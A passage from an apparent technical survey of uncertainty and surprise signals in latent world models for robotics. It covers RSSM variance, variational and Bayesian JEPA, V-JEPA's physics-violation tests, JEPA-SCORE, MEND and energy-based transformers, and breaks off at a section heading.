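A miss of 0.5 adds 12.5 nats when the prior was narrow but only about 0.1 when it was wide, an advantage over a plain distance, which would be 0.5 in both cases. But the first row shows a divergence of 1.81 nats even though the forecast's mean was exactly right, because the image resolved uncertainty that was already in the prior. An alarm set at 1 nat would therefore go off every time a block came out from behind a curtain. The term (μ_q − μ_p)²/(2σ_p²) isolates the contribution of the miss and is 0 in the first row.

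The divergence can also be too low. Training pulls the posterior towards the prior, and an encoder that hasn't learned to represent an object may return a posterior close to the prior when that object appears. The divergence then doesn't rise, even though the image differs from the forecast.

### The RSSM overestimates randomness

Becker and Neumann (2022), in *On Uncertainty in Deep State Space Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, traced a distortion in the prior's variance to the way the RSSM infers its states. Its posterior at time t uses only images up to t, even in training, when the whole recording is available. Exact inference would also use the later images (smoothing). Because the RSSM leaves them out, its bound cannot become tight even for a linear system with Gaussian noise.

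They illustrate the effect with a person who says that a box contains a hamster, but a cat jumps out when the box is opened. A learner that smooths concludes that the person was wrong and the box held a cat all along. A learner that cannot revise its earlier belief must conclude that hamsters sometimes turn into cats. Similarly, an RSSM attributes its past mistakes about the state to randomness in the world.

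Becker and Neumann tested this on a simulated system with four state variables and a true transition variance of 0.01, using 1,000 sequences of 50 steps. Training with smoothing recovered the correct variance, while the RSSM objective gave a much larger one. The smoothed model's estimate of the transition matrix was also about ten times closer to the truth. Replacing exact smoothing with a neural network made no difference, so the RSSM objective caused the error.

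For a warning system, this means the prior's variance partly reflects past corrections to the model's beliefs. Excess variance also makes the divergence a weaker signal, because a prior variance four times too large reduces the divergence's prediction-error term to a quarter of what it should be.

The overestimate seems to help agents learn, however. When Becker and Neumann added smoothing to the RSSM, its agents earned less reward. Adding Monte Carlo dropout, which estimates epistemic uncertainty by randomly switching off parts of the network, did not recover the lost reward. They suggest that the inflated variance keeps the model from becoming overconfident in situations it has rarely seen. Their own model, the Variational Recurrent Kalman Network, combines exact smoothing in a latent space with dropout. It matched the RSSM on standard simulated control tasks, which are almost deterministic,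 and did better when the researchers hid parts of the image, dropped observations or mixed sensors running at different rates. The rewards show that better uncertainty estimates can help an agent combine evidence, but not whether those estimates identify wrong predictions.

*KalMamba* (2024) aims to make probabilistic state-space models more efficient for reinforcement learning under uncertainty. Berger and colleagues use Becker and Neumann's RSSM implementation and add an ensemble to measure epistemic uncertainty, which the RSSM does not represent on its own.

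### Variational JEPA

A joint-embedding model usually predicts a single point. Huang (2026), in *VJEPA*, notes that minimizing squared error is equivalent to fitting a Gaussian with a fixed variance, so an ordinary JEPA implicitly assigns the same uncertainty to every prediction. Variational JEPA (VJEPA) makes the distribution explicit. From the current latent state s and side information ξ, such as an action or the time to look ahead, it predicts p(s′ | s, ξ), typically a Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. A second encoder, whose weights are a slow moving average of the first one's, turns the next observation o′ into a target distribution q(s′ | o′). The loss is

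E[−ln p(s′ | s, ξ)] + β KL(q(s′ | o′) ‖ N(0, I)),

where the average E is over draws of s′ from the target distribution. The first term trains the prediction. The second keeps the targets close to a standard normal distribution, and β sets its weight.

For one coordinate with predicted mean μ and variance σ², the first term is (s′ − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ ln σ² plus a constant, and it is smallest when σ² equals the average squared error. Huang explains that the targets must be random draws, because if they were the target encoder's means, the predictor could match them exactly and shrink its variance to zero. The predicted variance therefore includes the target encoder's own variance v. Huang describes training v through the KL term, which for a target with mean m is ½(m² + v − 1 − ln v) and is smallest at v = 1 for every observation. If nothing else trains v, this adds 1 to every predicted variance.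 Two situations whose outcomes have variances of 0.04 and 0.25 would then get predicted variances of 1.04 and 1.25, which reduces the ratio between them from about 6 to 1.2.

*A Stochastic Latent Variable Generalization of Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (2026) makes a related criticism, that a fixed prior pulls every target towards the same uninformative distribution. It also argues that such a prior cannot represent one image as more ambiguous than another. That objection does not apply to VJEPA's predictor, whose variance can depend on the current state. *Quantum-JEPA* (2026), which adapts the public code for VJEPA's experiment on videos of moving digits as a baseline, reports that this code uses a different method. A "calibration loss" trains only the part of the network that outputs the variance, so that it learns the typical size of the errors around the predicted mean. The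 name does not imply that anyone has tested the variances for calibration.

### Uncertainty over several steps

To look further ahead, VJEPA averages its prediction over all the states it might be in:

p(s_{t+1}) = ∫ p(s_{t+1} | s_t, ξ) p(s_t) ds_t.

In practice, the model draws many samples of s_t, draws a successor for each, and repeats. The spread of the samples estimates the uncertainty at each step. Huang compares these samples to the members of an ensemble and presents them as a substitute that needs less compute.

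A predicted distribution over the next latent state can leave out uncertainty about the learned dynamics. Suppose a model has learned that a quantity is multiplied by 0.9 at each step, with added noise of variance 0.01. Starting from exactly 1, it predicts a mean of 0.35 and a standard deviation of 0.21 after ten steps. If the true factor is 1.1, the quantity will be around 2.6, more than ten predicted standard deviations from the predicted mean. Drawing more samples does not help, because every sample uses the same wrong factor. In an ensemble whose members had learned different factors, the spread of the predictions would reflect some of this uncertainty.

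VJEPA can also predict several steps ahead directly, but the result may not match a chain of single-step predictions. Huang's *Your Probabilistic JEPA Is Secretly a Hidden Markov Model* (2026) removes this mismatch for models with a finite number of latent states. The predictor becomes a fixed table of transition probabilities, and repeatedly multiplying the table by itself gives the forecast for any number of steps. The paper also proposes testing whether older observations help predict the model's errors. If they do, the latent state may have lost needed information, or the predictor may be using the state badly.

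A predicted variance may not affect which action a planner chooses. Huang proves that if the cost is quadratic and the predicted covariance does not depend on the action, the best action is the same with or without the uncertainty, because the variance adds the same amount to the expected cost of every action. To avoid poorly understood actions, a planner needs a variance that differs between actions or a separate rule for abstention.

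### Multiplying two experts

Bayesian JEPA, Huang's extension, multiplies two distributions over the next latent state and rescales the product so that it sums to one. The dynamics expert predicts where the system will go, and the prior expert describes where it should go, given a goal or a constraint η:

p(s′ | s, η) ∝ p_dyn(s′ | s) · p_prior(s′ | η).

The product is high only where both factors are high. For Gaussians, the precisions (inverse variances) add, and the product's mean is the average of the two means weighted by precision. A user can give the robot a new task by replacing the prior expert, without retraining the dynamics model.

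The variance of the product is a poor indicator of conflict between the experts. If the dynamics expert predicts 0 with variance 1 and the goal is 10 with variance 1, the product has mean 5 and variance 0.5. It is narrower than either factor, although their means are ten standard deviations apart and 5 is very unlikely under both. The conflict shows up in the constant that rescaling removes: before rescaling, the product integrates to about 4 × 10⁻¹², compared with 0.28 if the means had been equal. Normalising a set of energies also removes their overall level, as with inputs A and C. Because the combined distribution mixes a prediction with a goal, a system should judge the prediction's reliability from the dynamics expert alone.

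### The noisy-television experiments

Huang tested these models on a problem named after a thought experiment in which a curious agent cannot stop watching television static. A four-dimensional signal rotates steadily, a distractor drifts slowly, and a fixed linear map mixes both into 20 observed numbers. Each model has only four latent dimensions, so encoding the distractor leaves less room for the signal. Huang trained each model for 6,000 steps at nine distractor strengths, then fitted a linear regression to recover the signal from the model's latent state. The table gives the share of variance recovered (R²) on test data. At strength 8, the distractor is stronger than the signal.

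| Model | Signal, no distractor | Signal, strength 4 | Signal, strength 8 | Distractor, strength 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 1.000 | 0.730 | 0.499 | 0.620 |
| Next-observation predictor | 0.999 | 0.756 | 0.578 | 0.449 |
| JEPA | 0.930 | 0.999 | 0.930 | 0.183 |
| VJEPA | 0.999 | 0.993 | 0.870 | 0.251 |
| Bayesian JEPA | 0.981 | 0.899 | 0.841 | 0.238 |

The two models that reconstruct observations lose much of the signal as the distractor gets stronger, while the three joint-embedding models keep most of it. Predicting a distribution did not improve on the ordinary JEPA at the highest distractor strength. The ranking among the three is uncertain because the figures come from a single random seed and the ordinary JEPA's score varies between 0.84 and 0.999 with no clear relation to distractor strength. With other seeds, Huang saw its score occasionally fall below 0.5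 and found the probabilistic versions more stable.

These experiments do not test calibration or out-of-distribution detection. The score for VJEPA uses only the predicted mean, so it would not reveal a variance that was far too small. The distractor has the same strength in training and testing, so the model has already seen it. A calibration test would count how often the next latent state falls inside the model's 90% interval. A test of unfamiliar conditions could change how the signals are mixed or how fast the rotation is, and check whether the predicted variance rises. Huang does remark that the variances become uncalibrated if the regularization is too weak.

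The ICML 2026 version of *VJEPA* adds experiments on nonlinear systems, image benchmarks including the STL-10 photograph collection, and a simulated running cheetah. Its abstract again reports that the joint-embedding models are more robust to distractors than models that reconstruct observations, but does not mention calibration or unfamiliar inputs.

### Several possible futures

A single Gaussian is a poor way to represent a choice between two outcomes. If a car will end up at either −1 or 1 with equal probability, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, the best-fitting Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01. Its most likely point is 0, where the car will almost never be. Huang suspects that this limitation explains some of VJEPA's lower scores.

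*MDN-VJEPA* (2026) replaces the single Gaussian with a mixture of Gaussians. The variance then splits into a part within each branch, 0.01 in the example, and a part between the branches, 1. A planner can use this split to distinguish noise around one outcome from several distinct possible outcomes, but both parts measure aleatoric uncertainty. Each component covers a sequence of future steps, so a predicted path does not jump between branches. *Branch-JEPA* (2026) instead predicts a distribution over a finite set of outcomes.

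*UWM-JEPA* (Radha and Goktas, 2026) addresses a different problem, which is that a model may not preserve its uncertainty through an imagined rollout. It replaces the latent vector with a density matrix, an object from quantum mechanics that represents a mixture of possible hidden states, though the computation runs on an ordinary computer. The matrix's eigenvalues are non-negative and sum to one, like probabilities. The predictor applies a unitary transformation, a kind of rotation, which changes the matrix but preserves its eigenvalues and therefore its entropy.

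In the main test, the model was given the start of a sequence and a list of actions. A linear classifier then used the model's imagined state to predict whether a hidden velocity would be positive five steps later. Accuracy was 0.77 with the correct actions and 0.64 with wrong ones, so the predictions depended on the actions. A recurrent JEPA of the same size, trained the same way, always gave the more common answer and scored 0.53. This shows an advantage over one way of training a JEPA, but simpler recurrent networks trained directly on the question did better, scoring 0.94 to 0.96. Training the model also requires a simulator that can replay the same moment with different actions.

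Radha and Goktas do not claim that the density matrix gives calibrated probabilities. Its entropy also would not help detect growing errors during a rollout, because it is the same after 30 imagined steps as at the start, however far the prediction has drifted. The entropy of the smaller matrix used for the model's output can change, but they did not test whether it tracks errors.

### Small variances on unfamiliar inputs

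A predicted variance mostly estimates aleatoric uncertainty because of its training loss. Where the training data contain many similar situations, the loss is lowest when the variance equals the average squared prediction error, which includes both the randomness of the outcomes and any remaining model error. The loss has no term for inputs unlike anything in the data, so the variance there depends on how the network extrapolates.

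Extrapolating a learned standard deviation can make a model more confident the further it gets from its training data. Suppose the training inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the standard deviation of the outcomes falls exponentially from 1 at input 0 to 0.1 at input 1. A network that has learned the logarithm of the standard deviation as a straight line fits these data perfectly, but at input 2 it predicts a standard deviation of 0.01. Similarly, if a robot practised only on slow and moderately fast pushes, and its predictions were better for the faster ones, it could become overconfident about very fast pushes.

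The entropy formula for ensemble disagreement has a counterpart for variances. Across several models that fit the data equally well,

total variance = average of the predicted variances + variance of the predicted means.

If two such models predict 0 and 3, each with variance 0.01, the first term (the average of their variances) is 0.01 and the second (the variance of their means) is 2.25. A single network can supply only the first term, so Becker and Neumann add dropout and others add ensembles.

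A single variance will sometimes rise on an unfamiliar input, for example when a dark room resembles dim training images on which the model predicted badly. Whether it does so reliably has to be tested, and the closest test uses still images. *Joint Embedding Variational Bayes* (Oji and Fieguth, 2026) describes a joint-embedding model with a learned variance for each feature, and reports strong results using the model's likelihoods to detect out-of-distribution images. In an earlier version of the paper, the likelihoods beat comparable self-supervised methods at anomaly detection on CIFAR-10 with one class treated as normal. The model scores images it has already received, and does not use actions or predict a sequence of states.

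## Surprise and density scores in joint-embedding models

Without a predicted variance, a joint-embedding model needs another way to detect unreliable predictions. The system can measure the prediction error once it observes the outcome. Before then, it can estimate how common images like the current one are in the training data, or how plausible the predicted latent state is.

### How a JEPA avoids collapse

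Training a JEPA reduces the distance between the predictor's output, Pred(Enc(x)), and the encoding of the next observation, Enc(y). In a world model, the predictor also receives the action. An encoder that gives every image the same latent state brings this distance to zero but is useless. This failure is called complete collapse. In dimensional collapse, the latent states still vary, but only in a few directions.

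V-JEPA, Meta's joint-embedding model for video, guards against this by taking its targets from a slowly updated second encoder, as does Huang's similarly named VJEPA. VICReg, another safeguard, penalizes correlations between latent coordinates and any coordinate whose standard deviation across a batch falls below a set value. Planning can depend heavily on such loss terms. Terver and colleagues trained a world model for a navigation task that reached 97% planning success with all its terms, but only 1% without the term that trains the model to recover the action from successive latent states.

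Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replace these safeguards with the requirement that the latent states follow an isotropic Gaussian across the dataset, with the same variance in every direction. They prove that this distribution is the best choice when the later tasks are unknown. Linear regression shows part of the reason. With two uncorrelated coordinates, the total variance of the fitted coefficients is proportional to the sum of the coordinates' inverse variances. That sum is 2 if both coordinates have variance 1, but 10.5 if the variances are 1.9 and 0.1, even though the variances add up to 2 in both cases.

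Testing whether points in hundreds of dimensions are Gaussian is difficult, so LeJEPA's regularizer, SIGReg, projects them onto many random lines and compares the distribution along each line with a standard normal. If the projections onto all lines match, so does the full distribution. A collapsed encoder would produce a spike on every line and a large penalty. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, use this method to train a world model with 15 million parameters directly from pixels. Its loss is

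‖ẑ − z‖² + λ SIGReg(Z),

where ẑ is the predicted next latent state, z is the encoding of the actual next image, Z is a batch of latent states and λ is 0.1.

The constraint applies to the whole collection of latent states and doesn't specify the range of outcomes that could follow a particular one. But it does give the energy a rough scale. LeWorldModel's latent states have 192 numbers, so if each has variance 1, a predictor that always output the average latent state would have an average energy of 192. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026) prove in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* that for a broad class of worlds with additive noise, a LeJEPA encoder recovers the underlying variables up to a linear map. In those worlds, a wrong prediction about a physical quantity would appear as a distance between the predicted and actual latent states.

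### Zero energy for every input

Leaving out the action for brevity, the energy of a joint-embedding model is

E(x, y) = ‖Enc(y) − Pred(Enc(x))‖².

Before the outcome is observed, the energy contains no information about uncertainty. Its minimum is always zero, at the model's own prediction, whether the input shows a block at rest on a table or a coin in the air. Plotted over all possible target embeddings, the energy is a round bowl, and changing the input only moves the bowl. Inputs B and C from the earlier example could not occur in such a model, because B had three separate outcomes at zero and C had a lowest energy of 10.

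The argument assumes that the target embedding can be any vector, but real images may not produce every vector. Suppose the latent state is the position of the car from the earlier example, which ends up at −1 or 1. The predicted average, 0, matches no real image, and both real outcomes have an energy of 1. The lowest energy over real images is therefore 1 rather than 0, which would reveal a problem, but finding this minimum requires knowing which latent states are possible, and the energy function does not contain that information.

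Once the car has moved, the energy is always 1, even though no single prediction could have done better. High energy can therefore result from chance as well as from a mistake.

### Surprise at impossible events

Developmental psychologists test what infants know about physics by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and measuring how long they look at each. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applied this design to V-JEPA. The two videos in a pair differ in one event, such as whether a ball that rolls behind a screen reappears. V-JEPA encodes a few frames and predicts the latent states of the frames that follow. Surprise is the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and actual latent states, averaged over starting points throughout the video. The video with the higher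 surprise is classified as the impossible one, so random guessing would be 50% accurate.

V-JEPA identified the impossible video in 98% of pairs from IntPhys and 66% from GRASP, which both use simulated scenes, and in 62% from InfLevel-lab, which uses real ones. VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, did only slightly better than untrained networks. So did Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two 2024 language models that can process video, when Garrido and colleagues asked them which video was impossible.

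Five smaller V-JEPA models were compared with 20 untrained networks to see which violations V-JEPA detects. The table lists the properties for which training made a significant difference, with accuracy in percent.

| Property violated | Benchmark | V-JEPA | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object permanence | IntPhys | 85.7 | 51.4 |
| Continuity of motion | IntPhys | 86.3 | 51.2 |
| Constancy of shape | IntPhys | 83.7 | 51.7 |
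| Support | GRASP | 98.1 | 58.4 |
| Gravity | GRASP | 74.9 | 55.3 |
| Object permanence | GRASP | 70.7 | 54.1 |
| Continuity of motion | GRASP | 65.0 | 55.0 |
| Inertia | GRASP | 62.0 | 54.3 |
| Object permanence | InfLevel-lab | 72.1 | 52.5 |

On GRASP, V-JEPA showed no significant gain for colour changes, solid objects passing through each other, or collisions. It also showed none for gravity or solidity on InfLevel-lab. Those two InfLevel-lab tests depend on an earlier clip that introduces the objects, but V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time. For solidity and collisions, Garrido and colleagues suspect that such interactions are too rare in the training videos. This gap is worrying for robotics, because a robot that manipulates objects mostly has to predict contact between them.

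A robot also has no second video for comparison. For violations of object permanence on IntPhys, the average surprise was about 0.57 for impossible videos and 0.56 for possible ones, with standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.016. Taking the highest surprise in each video instead gave 0.61 and 0.58. If the scores are roughly normal, the reported test statistics imply an AUROC of about 0.66 for the average and 0.86 for the maximum. For violations of continuity, the AUROC for the maximum is only about 0.71. Ordinary events, such as an object entering the picture, also cause spikes in surprise. Garrido and colleagues filtered out many of these spikes by computing the surprise with several context lengths and keeping the lowest value.

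Unlike V-JEPA, LeWorldModel takes actions as input. Maes and colleagues tested it in three simulated environments: a dot moving between two rooms, a dot pushing a T-shaped block, and a robot arm handling a cube. They compared an unaltered run with one in which an object abruptly changed colour and one in which objects jumped to random positions. Surprise rose significantly after the jumps in all three environments (p < 0.01). The colour changes caused smaller increases that were not significant. A detector of changed dynamics should respond this way, although a jump across the scene is much easier to notice than a block that moves slightly less than predicted. *Depth-Regularized JEPA World Models Learn More Transferable Representations* (2026) also reports near-perfect detection of artificially altered clips in recordings from real outdoor robots, but its violations included sudden changes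 of lighting.

### One threshold for possible and impossible events

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, November 2026) reported a stricter test, using simulated videos of a sphere falling towards either a solid platform or an opening. The sphere stops at the height of the platform in half of the videos and keeps falling in the other half. Each motion is identical in both settings, so only the platform determines which event is possible. V-JEPA 2 received the first 12 of 48 frames and predicted the rest.

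| | Sphere stops | Sphere keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible, higher error | Impossible, lower error |
| Opening | Impossible, higher error | Possible, lower error |

Stopping produced the higher average error in both settings, so the error ranked the events correctly over the opening but incorrectly over the platform. The error depended on the kind of motion, not on whether it was physically possible. This is consistent with V-JEPA's earlier failures on solidity.

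Hristov and colleagues then set a single threshold on 24 separate scenes and applied it to 256 new ones. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on possible and impossible events, was 53.9% overall, 80.7% over the opening and 27.1% over the platform. Over the platform, the threshold flagged every lawful stop, so it must have caught only about 54% of the spheres that passed through solid matter. Overall, it flagged about 69% of the possible events.

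Appearance also affects the error. Reversing the actions given to LeWorldModel raised its error, as it should, but so did recolouring objects, even though the simulated physics was unchanged. Maes and colleagues' non-significant result for colour therefore seems less reassuring. In DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of the image encoder DINOv2, a 60-degree change of hue raised the error by 0.050, while a wrong action that altered the picture by a similar amount raised it by 0.003. But on videos of colliding and sliding objects, a colour shift that lasted for the whole clip lowered V-JEPA 2's error, while replacing the clip with one frozen frame raised it.

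One reason for such results may be that the score averages over the whole image, most of which has nothing to do with the violation. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) measures surprise only at the time and place of the impossible event. This is a better test of what a model has learned, but a robot could not use it as an alarm, because someone has to mark the event first.

### Density from the encoder's Jacobian

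*Gaussian Embeddings* (Balestriero, Ballas et al., 2025) argues that an encoder can satisfy the Gaussian constraint only by learning how dense the training data are, which is a useful side effect. To see why in one dimension, suppose 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, the other 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2, and the encoder has to spread its outputs evenly between 0 and 1. It must map the first interval to nine tenths of the output range and the second to the remaining tenth. Its slope is then 0.9 in the first interval and 0.1 in the second, which equals the density of the data in each.

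With many dimensions, the Jacobian J(x) takes the place of the slope. It is the matrix of derivatives of every latent coordinate with respect to every pixel. Its singular values σ₁, σ₂, … are the factors by which the encoder stretches small changes to the image in perpendicular directions, and their product is the change in volume. By the rule for changing coordinates, an invertible encoder gives

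p(Enc(x)) = p(x) / (σ₁σ₂ ⋯ σ_K).

The latent states lie close to a sphere, as Gaussian samples in many dimensions do, and spread evenly over it. The left side is therefore about the same for all images, so p(x) must be proportional to the product of the singular values. Taking the logarithm gives

JEPA-SCORE(x) = Σ log σ_k(J(x)),

which should be low for rare images. All the information lies in the stretching, because the latent states themselves have nearly constant density. A safety filter for a Jenga-playing robot takes the other route and measures density on latent states alone.

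Real encoders are not invertible. They give many images the same latent state, and the constraint determines only the total density of such a group. The proof therefore assumes that the images in a group are versions of one original, such as different crops, and that training has reached its optimum. Training also imposes the Gaussian only on familiar images, which is a more serious problem for a warning system. An unfamiliar image may be encoded far from the sphere, where the left side of the equation is no longer constant and no loss has shaped the Jacobian.

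The evidence is mostly qualitative. On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94 and usually rose with more training samples. Balestriero and colleagues also computed the score for 5,000 images from each of several collections, using DINOv2, two versions of the joint-embedding model I-JEPA, and MetaCLIP, which learns from images with captions. Handwritten digits and pictures of galaxies tended to score lower than ImageNet photographs, the opposite of the likelihood paradox. Within bird classes, flying birds scored high and seated ones low. The paper reports no AUROC or false-alarm rate for these comparisons.

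In *Beyond Generative Priors*, Park and Um (2026) examined the 25 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest scores under DINOv2. Of these, 60% were birds and 24% aeroplanes, many of them ostriches and stealth aircraft. These are plausible rarities in a collection of web images, but a robot needs to know whether an image is rare in the data that trained its predictor. DINO-WM combines an encoder trained on 142 million images with a predictor trained on recordings from a single simulated task. An ordinary kitchen could therefore get a high JEPA-SCORE from a model whose predictor was trained only on motion in a maze.

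The score also takes a lot of computation. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and an encoder with 384 outputs, the Jacobian has about 58 million entries, and ordinary backpropagation needs 384 backward passes to compute it. Park and Um, who use the score to steer an image generator towards rare pictures, call the exact calculation prohibitive and estimate only the ten or so largest singular values. They found this sufficient for steering, but this does not show that the shortened sum would rank a robot's observations correctly. *LeCellModel* (2026), which applies the score to gene activity in single cells, estimates that a transformer with 100 million parameters would need roughly 2,000 times as much computation as its own small network. It treats the result as a relative score, not a calibrated density.

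### Plausibility of the predicted latent state

JEPA-SCORE depends only on the current image, so it does not change with the robot's next action. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) examine the predicted latent state instead. They call it a hallucination if the environment could not produce it from the current state, for instance because the agent has passed through a wall. Their detector is a small network that learns what real successor states look like and leaves the world model's weights unchanged.

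The simplest version of this idea would fit one Gaussian to valid latent states and flag predictions far from its centre. Alrasheed and colleagues use that as a baseline. MEND itself learns the slope of the log-density, which, as in score matching, avoids the partition function:

1. Take a recorded transition from z to z′ and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to z′.
2. Train the network to estimate, from z and the noisy version of z′, the direction and size of the step that removes the noise.
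3. Give the trained network the current state and the world model's prediction. A long step means that the prediction is far from any state that normally follows.

The latent state in DINO-WM is a grid of 196 vectors, one per image patch, and the network outputs a step for each. The prediction is probably wrong at the patches with the longest steps, and adding a small multiple of each step corrects it. The network never trains on the world model's predictions, and one pass through it takes about half as much computation as one prediction.

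Alrasheed and colleagues tested MEND on two simulated navigation tasks. They counted a prediction as wrong if its error was above the median. The patch scores in the table are areas under the precision–recall curve, for which guessing gives 0.50. The last column shows the change in latent error after one correction.

| Task | AUROC, MEND | AUROC, single Gaussian | Locating wrong patches | Correction |
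|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 0.801 | 0.648 | 0.712 | −6.4% |
| PointMaze | 0.691 | 0.631 | 0.874 | −3.0% |

Detection is useful on Wall but weak on PointMaze, where it barely beats the Gaussian. Finding the wrong patches works better in PointMaze, because the errors concentrate in a small part of the picture. The corrections improved at least 98% of predictions, but only slightly. They lowered the error by 8.2% at the first step and 3.5% at the ninth when repeated at every step of an imagined rollout on Wall. Alrasheed and colleagues did not test whether the corrections would help a robot plan better.

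### Familiar-looking predictions

A predictor trained on ordinary outcomes may output one of them even when its input is unfamiliar, and a plausibility test would then pass the prediction. One of MEND's illustrations comes close to this. After 17 imagined steps in PointMaze, the predicted agent is in a part of the maze that the real agent never visits, yet the prediction decodes to a normal picture of the maze.

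MEND has a partial defence because it scores each prediction together with the previous state. A normal picture of the agent at the far end of the maze is suspicious if the agent was at the near end one step earlier. Predictions that blend two futures, like the car at position 0, should also stand out because they resemble neither future.

Errors are harder to detect when the predicted state is wrong but still possible. For a robot in a corridor, for example, the valid latent states form a line. MEND can detect a prediction that lies off the line. But if the robot will stop at two metres and the model predicts one, the prediction is still on the line and looks valid. Alrasheed and colleagues describe such a state as a valid alternative future that no corrector could distinguish from the truth, and they list the assumption that hallucinations lie away from valid states as a limitation of the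 method.

Including the action did not solve the problem in the experiments, even though only one of the two stopping points follows from the command. One network inferred the action from the current and predicted states and compared it with the real one. Its AUROC on Wall was 0.490, no better than guessing, because the world model had used the action to make its prediction, so even its wrong predictions were consistent with that action. Giving the action to MEND's own network left the AUROC at 0.799.

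An unfamiliar starting state weakens the defence further. MEND's network learned from about 500 trajectories in the same environment, so it has to extrapolate in the same places as the world model. Both tests used DINO-WM's training environments without changing their appearance or dynamics.

The objection also applies to the heavier block. The model predicts an ordinary slide of ten centimetres, so nothing in the prediction would cause MEND to flag it. JEPA-SCORE stays the same, as would any score computed from the input alone. A floor that has become slippery causes the same problem. Only the prediction error observed after the push can reveal either change.

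## Learned energies that trigger more computation or abstention

MEND corrects a finished prediction with a small step towards plausible states. An energy-based transformer (EBT) builds the whole prediction from such steps, and the energy that guides them also serves as its estimate of uncertainty. A question-answering system for women's health computes a learned energy for each incoming question and declines to answer if the energy is too high.

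### Prediction by gradient descent

Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*, train a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to output a single number E(x, ŷ) for a context x and a candidate prediction ŷ. The context might be the start of a sentence and the candidate a set of probabilities for the next word. The model predicts as follows:

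1. Fill ŷ with random noise.
2. Compute the energy and its slope with respect to ŷ.
3. Move ŷ a short way downhill, to ŷ − α∇E(x, ŷ), where α is the step size.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. To use more computation, take more steps, or start from several random points and keep the result with the lowest energy.

Training runs the same descent, measures how far the final ŷ is from the true outcome, and adjusts the energy function so that the next descent ends closer. It needs no examples of wrong outcomes. Gladstone and colleagues also randomly vary the step size and number of steps, and add noise, so that the energy has a useful slope away from the most direct path.

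They interpret a high final energy, or an energy that does not settle, as uncertainty. In their example sentences, the energy fell quickly for words such as "the" and "but" and stayed higher for "fox" and "problem". In a video, the energy was high while the frame was almost empty, fell when a blue garment came into view, and rose again when the garment left. It seems to respond to ambiguity, since almost anything could enter an empty frame. These examples do not measure how often high-energy predictions are wrong.

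The training loss gives no reason to expect energies to be comparable between inputs, because it depends only on the predictions, and the descent reaches those using only the energy's slope. Suppose the energy is ŷ²/2 for one input and 10 + ŷ²/2 for another. Starting from 4 with a step size of 0.5, both descents pass through 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The predictions and losses are the same, but the final energies are 0.03 and 10.03. The added constant doesn't change which candidate has the lowest energy for a given input, but it can change whether a prediction passes an abstention threshold shared by all inputs.

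The extra computation improves predictions. On four text collections unlike the training data, taking more steps and choosing among candidate predictions lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, by up to 29%. The gain was larger for collections that were less like the training data. An image version trained to remove noise at one level also outperformed a diffusion transformer when that noise level was doubled, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 23.3 decibels against 19.6. Neither result shows whether the energy would have flagged the bad predictions. Gladstone and colleagues also set the number of steps themselves in these comparisons.

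None of these models is a full world model. The closest predicts the next video frame from earlier ones, but does not take an action as input. EBTs also have difficulty when there are many distinct correct outcomes, as there would be when modelling traffic at a junction. This is probably because training favours a single low-energy region around the right answer.

### A robot policy that descends an energy

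*EBT-Policy* (Davies, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robot control. Its network receives camera images, joint positions and sometimes a written instruction, and assigns an energy to a sequence of future actions. The network is a policy, a rule for choosing actions, and does not predict their consequences. Training compares the actions at every step of the descent with those of a human demonstrator.

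The descent stops when the length of the energy's gradient falls below a threshold, or after 20 steps. Davies and colleagues describe this as spending more computation on uncertain situations. But a small gradient only means that the actions have stopped changing, which can also happen at a local minimum where the actions are bad. The energy's level separately affects the step size, which is proportional to exp(E), so an energy of 1 makes each step 2.7 times as long as an energy of 0. Training therefore constrains the level in this model because it controls step length, but the level need not match the probability of failure.

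The main comparison is with Diffusion Policy, which also starts from random actions but removes the noise on a fixed schedule. The table gives success rates in percent. For the four simulated tasks, Diffusion Policy uses 100 steps, each evaluation has 50 trials, and the rates shown are the highest reached.

| Task | Setting | Diffusion Policy | EBT-Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | Simulation | 100 | 100 |
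| Can | Simulation | 100 | 100 |
| Square | Simulation | 92 | 98 |
| Tool Hang | Simulation | 44 | 68 |
| Folding a towel | Real robot | 10 | 86 |
| Placing a pan on a rack | Real robot | 65 | 75 |
| Passing and placing a block | Real robot | 90 | 92 |

EBT-Policy needed as few as two steps, while a Diffusion Policy with ten steps failed every simulated trial. The advantage on Square was three trials out of 50. Davies and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated success rates are somewhat below those in the original Diffusion Policy paper, probably because of different settings. They also acknowledge that Diffusion Policy is still more stable to train and better at sampling from several distinct courses of action.

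In Tool Hang, the robot must hang a tool on a hook. When contact rotated the hook to a position absent from the demonstrations, Diffusion Policy let go of the tool and failed. EBT-Policy repositioned the tool and tried again, although no demonstration contained a retry. In 12 frames from one such run, the energy was high at the failed attempt and low at the successful correction.

Davies and colleagues conclude that the policy uses its energy to decide whether to continue or retry, but the published procedure contains no such decision. Each time it replans, the policy runs a new descent from the latest images, regardless of the previous energy. The high energy may accompany the recovery without causing it, and one run cannot establish how often high energy precedes failure. The high energy also appeared only once the cameras could see the displaced hook.

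### Testing energy against error

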